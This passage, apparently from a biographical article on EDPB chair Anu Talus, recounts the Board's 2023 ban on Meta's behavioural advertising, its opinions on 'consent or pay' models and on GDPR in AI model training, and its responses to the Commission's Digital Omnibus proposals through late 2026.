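Talus spoke most sharply about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The company relies on behavioural advertising, which means choosing ads based on what people do online, and it had argued that its contract with users gave it a legal basis for this. The Board rejected that argument in December 2022, before Talus became chair. In January 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta 390 million euros and ordered it to comply.

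Norway's authority was not satisfied with what followed, and on 14 July 2023 it banned Meta from basing behavioural advertising on contract or legitimate interest. As an urgent national measure, the ban could apply only in Norway and for at most three months, so in September the authority asked the Board for a final ban across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Norway could start this procedure even though it has no vote on the Board. On 27 October the Board instructed Ireland's authority to impose the ban, which it did on 10 November.

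The urgency procedure requires more than a breach of the law. The EDPB (2023) explained that Meta was still using unsuitable legal bases and had not obeyed the Irish orders, and that waiting for the usual procedure would have exposed users to serious and irreparable harm. The Board's other ground was that the Irish authority had missed the deadline for answering a Norwegian request for assistance, in which case the GDPR presumes urgency.

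"It is high time for Meta to bring its processing into compliance", Talus said in the EDPB's *86th Plenary meeting*. When the Board published the full decision in December, it repeated most of her statement but replaced that sentence with an explanation that the urgency procedure is for exceptional circumstances. Ireland had imposed the ban by then, so there was less reason to press Meta in public.

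The case also helps explain why, that November, Talus objected to the clause that would have confined urgent decisions to one country. Under that rule, the Board probably could not have extended Norway's ban to the rest of the EEA.

### "Consent or pay"

Meta sued the Norwegian authority in Oslo on 25 October 2023. Five days later, Meta announced that EU users would have to either pay for Facebook and Instagram without ads or consent to behavioural advertising. The Board's ban did not settle whether this was legal, because it covered only processing based on contract or legitimate interest. Meta said a July 2023 Court of Justice ruling had recognised this kind of subscription as a valid form of consent. Tobias Judin of the Norwegian authority doubted that users could consent freely to a company with so much power over them (Duball, *EDPB issues binding decision banning Meta's targeted advertising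 practices*).

The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities then asked the Board for an opinion, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion* (2024). The Board replied on 17 April 2024 with *Opinion 08/2024* (2024), which concluded that large online platforms cannot, in most cases, obtain valid consent if users' only choice is to consent or pay. The opinion also said that platforms should consider offering an equivalent alternative without a fee. In a statement carried by Nordot, Talus said that most users consent in order to use a service and "do not understand the full implications of their choices".

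In February 2024, 28 digital rights groups had urged the Board to reject the model altogether, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues opinion on ‘pay or consent’ model for behavioral advertising*. On the other side, Alliance Digitale, a French digital marketing association, argued in its *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on ‘Consent or Pay’ Models* (2024) that data protection authorities should not dictate business models or examine prices, and that many services could not afford a free version without behavioural advertising. It also wanted the opinion to cover only companies with power over their users.

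The Board did not prohibit the model as such and limited its opinion to large platforms, which partly answers the last point. The argument about cost is harder to judge. Nick Botton, a policy consultant, told Duball that Meta could rely more on contextual advertising, which matches ads to the page rather than the person. He did not know what that would cost Meta but doubted the company would go bankrupt.

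### Opinion 28/2024 on AI models

Ireland's authority asked the Board for an opinion on AI models on 4 September 2024, after the privacy group noyb had filed complaints about Meta, X and others using people's data to train AI. The national authorities had no common position. Talus and the Irish authority declared the file complete on 13 September, which gave the Board eight weeks. Talus used her power to add six more because the subject was complex, and the Board adopted the opinion on 17 December, days before the extended deadline.

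Ireland's first question was whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to the model, even though it did apply to the training. Hamburg's authority had argued that large language models do not store personal data, which LexBlog calls the Hamburg thesis. The Board rejected that position as a general rule.

The reasoning in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) begins with models that are meant to reproduce personal data. A speech model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice contains information about that person, so it cannot be anonymous. It is less clear whether other models are anonymous. They do not usually store the training data as separate records, but information about people may remain in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers have sometimes extracted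 it.

Such a model counts as anonymous only if the risk of somebody extracting personal data directly from it and the risk of somebody obtaining them through queries, even by accident, are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A publicly available model may therefore have to withstand more attempts to obtain personal data than a model that only a company's employees can use.

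The company has to support its claim with evidence. Authorities can check how it chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data, and whether it used differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no single person's data affects the model much. Filters on a model's answers may stop queries from revealing personal data, but they do not protect against someone with direct access to the parameters. Tests against known attacks show only whether the model resists those attacks. If the documentation does not support the claim, the authority can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

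Training on personal data always needs a legal basis. The GDPR does not rank its legal bases, so a company may rely on legitimate interest instead of consent if it passes a three-step test. Suppose it wants to train a chatbot on posts from public web forums. It must first name an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. This should be easy, since the Board gives a conversational agent for users as an example. The company must then show that it needs the personal data, and it fails if it could build the chatbot just as well without them. Finally, the rights and interests of the people in those posts must not outweigh the company's interest.

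The final step is the hardest. Forum users may never have dealt with the company, and some may not know that their posts are public. Their reasonable expectations matter a great deal, and a passage in a privacy policy is not enough to establish them. The company can strengthen its case with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. It could avoid sites that object to scraping (the automated collection of web pages), replace real names with invented ones, or let people opt out without giving a reason. It could also delay training to give people time to opt out. The Board does not say how many safeguards are enough, so even a careful company could not be sure of the result.

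Forums also contain posts about people's health or politics. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of such sensitive data. The Court of Justice has held that if a company collects mixed data that it cannot separate, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. The Board cited this ruling but did not analyse what it means for AI training. That is a large omission, because any sizeable scraped dataset almost certainly contains sensitive data.

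Ireland's last question was what happens if a company has trained a model unlawfully. An authority can fine the company or order it to delete data. If nothing milder is adequate, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, the kind of order that Talus had called severe in her first months as chair. Whether anyone may keep using the model depends on the circumstances:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach affects the later use.
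- If a different company uses it, that company should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or an authority had already found a breach.
- If the developer has really anonymised the model, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the original breach should not affect it.

The rule on anonymised models could reward a developer who trains a model unlawfully and anonymises it later. Authorities can still punish the developer for the training, but some companies might accept a fine to keep a valuable model.

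In the EDPB press release, Talus said that AI may bring many opportunities and benefits, and that innovation should happen "ethically, safely, and in a way that benefits everyone". Her comment was much milder than her remarks on Meta and did not address any of the disputed points.

### Reactions to the AI opinion

Industry liked the part on legitimate interest. Claudia Canelles Quaroni of the technology trade group CCIA Europe said it meant that "AI models can be properly trained using personal data", as quoted in *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That holds only for companies that pass all three steps. She also asked for more legal clarity, as did other readers. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations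 had hoped for practical solutions and had only partly got them.

*The EDPB’s Rorschach Test* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, compared the opinion to an inkblot in which everyone sees what they want to see. It objected that legitimate interest lets companies train AI on people's data without their permission. It also complained that the process was rushed and that some stakeholders had more say than others, although the Board had held a stakeholder event.

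The objection to legitimate interest is an objection to the GDPR itself, because the Board cannot remove a legal basis from the law. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, and lawyers who advise companies made it too. Ireland had wanted a common European position, but authorities that assess every case separately can still reach different results. Ireland's Data Protection Commission was nevertheless pleased with the opinion and expected it to help with the many AI complaints it had received.

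The Board responded to the demand for detail by promising guidelines on web scraping, which took more than 18 months. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the Board adopted the 22-page guidelines on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* reported that the guidelines treat legitimate interest as the most likely legal basis for scraping and practically rule out consent. They also cover sensitive data, which the opinion had left out.

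### The Helsinki Statement

In July 2025 the Board adopted the Helsinki Statement, in which it committed to making GDPR compliance easier. Clifford Chance (2025) summarised it as a call for practical simplification, more usable guidance and closer cooperation with other regulators.

The visible results are modest so far. When the Board finished its guidelines on blockchain in July 2026, it also published a report on the public consultation and a version of the guidelines with the changes marked. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), linked this to the statement's aim of more dialogue. The Board has also announced joint guidelines on information sharing with AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. These steps are useful, but they do not show whether small companies now find the law easier to follow.

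Talus said the work was still under way when she met the German authorities in November 2026. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, she said that companies and public bodies need support early, while they can still build data protection into their processes, and that the Board has to anticipate what they will need to know. She also wanted guidance that organisations can apply in practice and authorities can enforce effectively. Opinion 28/2024 does not meet that standard very well, since a company can follow it closely and still not know whether its AI training is lawful.

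### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission went further and proposed to change the law itself in the Digital Omnibus, published on 19 November 2025. A draft leaked before publication would have narrowed the protection of sensitive data that others can only infer, such as an illness guessed from someone's purchases. Newman (2025) reported in *EU's proposed GDPR changes draw criticism from privacy watchdog* that Talus said this "might be excessive", even if the aims were understandable. She accepted simplification only if the GDPR's core principles remained intact.

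Lewis Silkin's *Has the EU been sic omnibus* (2025) noted that the Commission had dropped this change from the final proposal. Newman's report came out on the same day as the proposal, so her public criticism was probably not the reason for dropping it.

The change to the definition of personal data stayed in. It concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. If a hospital sends coded patient records to a research company that has no key and no other realistic way to identify the patients, the records might not count as personal data in the company's hands. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for deciding this. Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) explained that the Commission relied on a Court of Justice ruling of September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*.

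The Board and the EDPS opposed the change in their joint opinion *Digital Omnibus* (10 February 2026), saying that it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what the law covers. Talus wrote that simplification was essential, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights", and urged the legislators not to adopt the new definition.

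The two sides partly agree. In its July 2026 guidelines on anonymisation, the Board accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. They disagree about how far that idea should go and who decides. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026) adds that the Board and the EDPS regretted the lack of a full impact assessment, which meant the Commission had not properly examined how the narrower definition would affect people's rights.

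They welcomed several other changes, including simpler cookie choices and a higher threshold for reporting data breaches. The higher threshold would also reduce the caseload of Talus's office in Finland.

The Commission proposed a specific provision on legitimate interest as a legal basis for developing and using AI. The Board and the EDPS considered it unnecessary because, under Opinion 28/2024, companies can already rely on that basis in some cases. They supported an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training incidentally, but wanted safeguards throughout a model's life cycle.

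A separate part of the package would amend the AI Act, and the joint opinion on it, from 20 January 2026, was also mixed. According to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* (2026), the two bodies wanted companies to use sensitive data to detect bias only where strictly necessary. They also wanted to keep companies' duties to register AI systems and train their staff in AI.

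Talus also discussed GDPR enforcement and possible changes to the law with Stephen Carroll in the Bloomberg interview *EU's Top Data Regulator Talks Tech Rules*. The law was by then under pressure from Brussels and from Washington, which criticised its effect on American technology companies.

The provision on AI became much more contentious in September 2026, when noyb's *AI* published a leaked compromise text from Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations among EU governments. By noyb's account, companies that use personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest, and Germany and several other countries supported this. Max Schrems, a campaigner at noyb, called it "digital expropriation". If noyb reads the text correctly, it would remove the balancing step from the Board's test, and the forum users in the example above would lose their main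 protection.

EU legislators were still working on the package in late November 2026. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, quoted the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, as saying that simplification "does not mean deregulation". Talus's position is similar, but they disagree about whether the new definition of personal data is consistent with it.

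### Wider views on AI and present role

Talus's known statements on AI and related technology are about personal data and fundamental rights. In a statement republished by Europrivacy, for example, she warned that smart glasses can record people without their knowledge, and that the risks are greater for children and in hospitals, schools and workplaces. She has made no known public statement on dangers of AI beyond data protection, such as systems that escape human control.

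At the end of November 2026 she was still chair of the Board, and her official EDPB biography lists the Finnish post alongside it.
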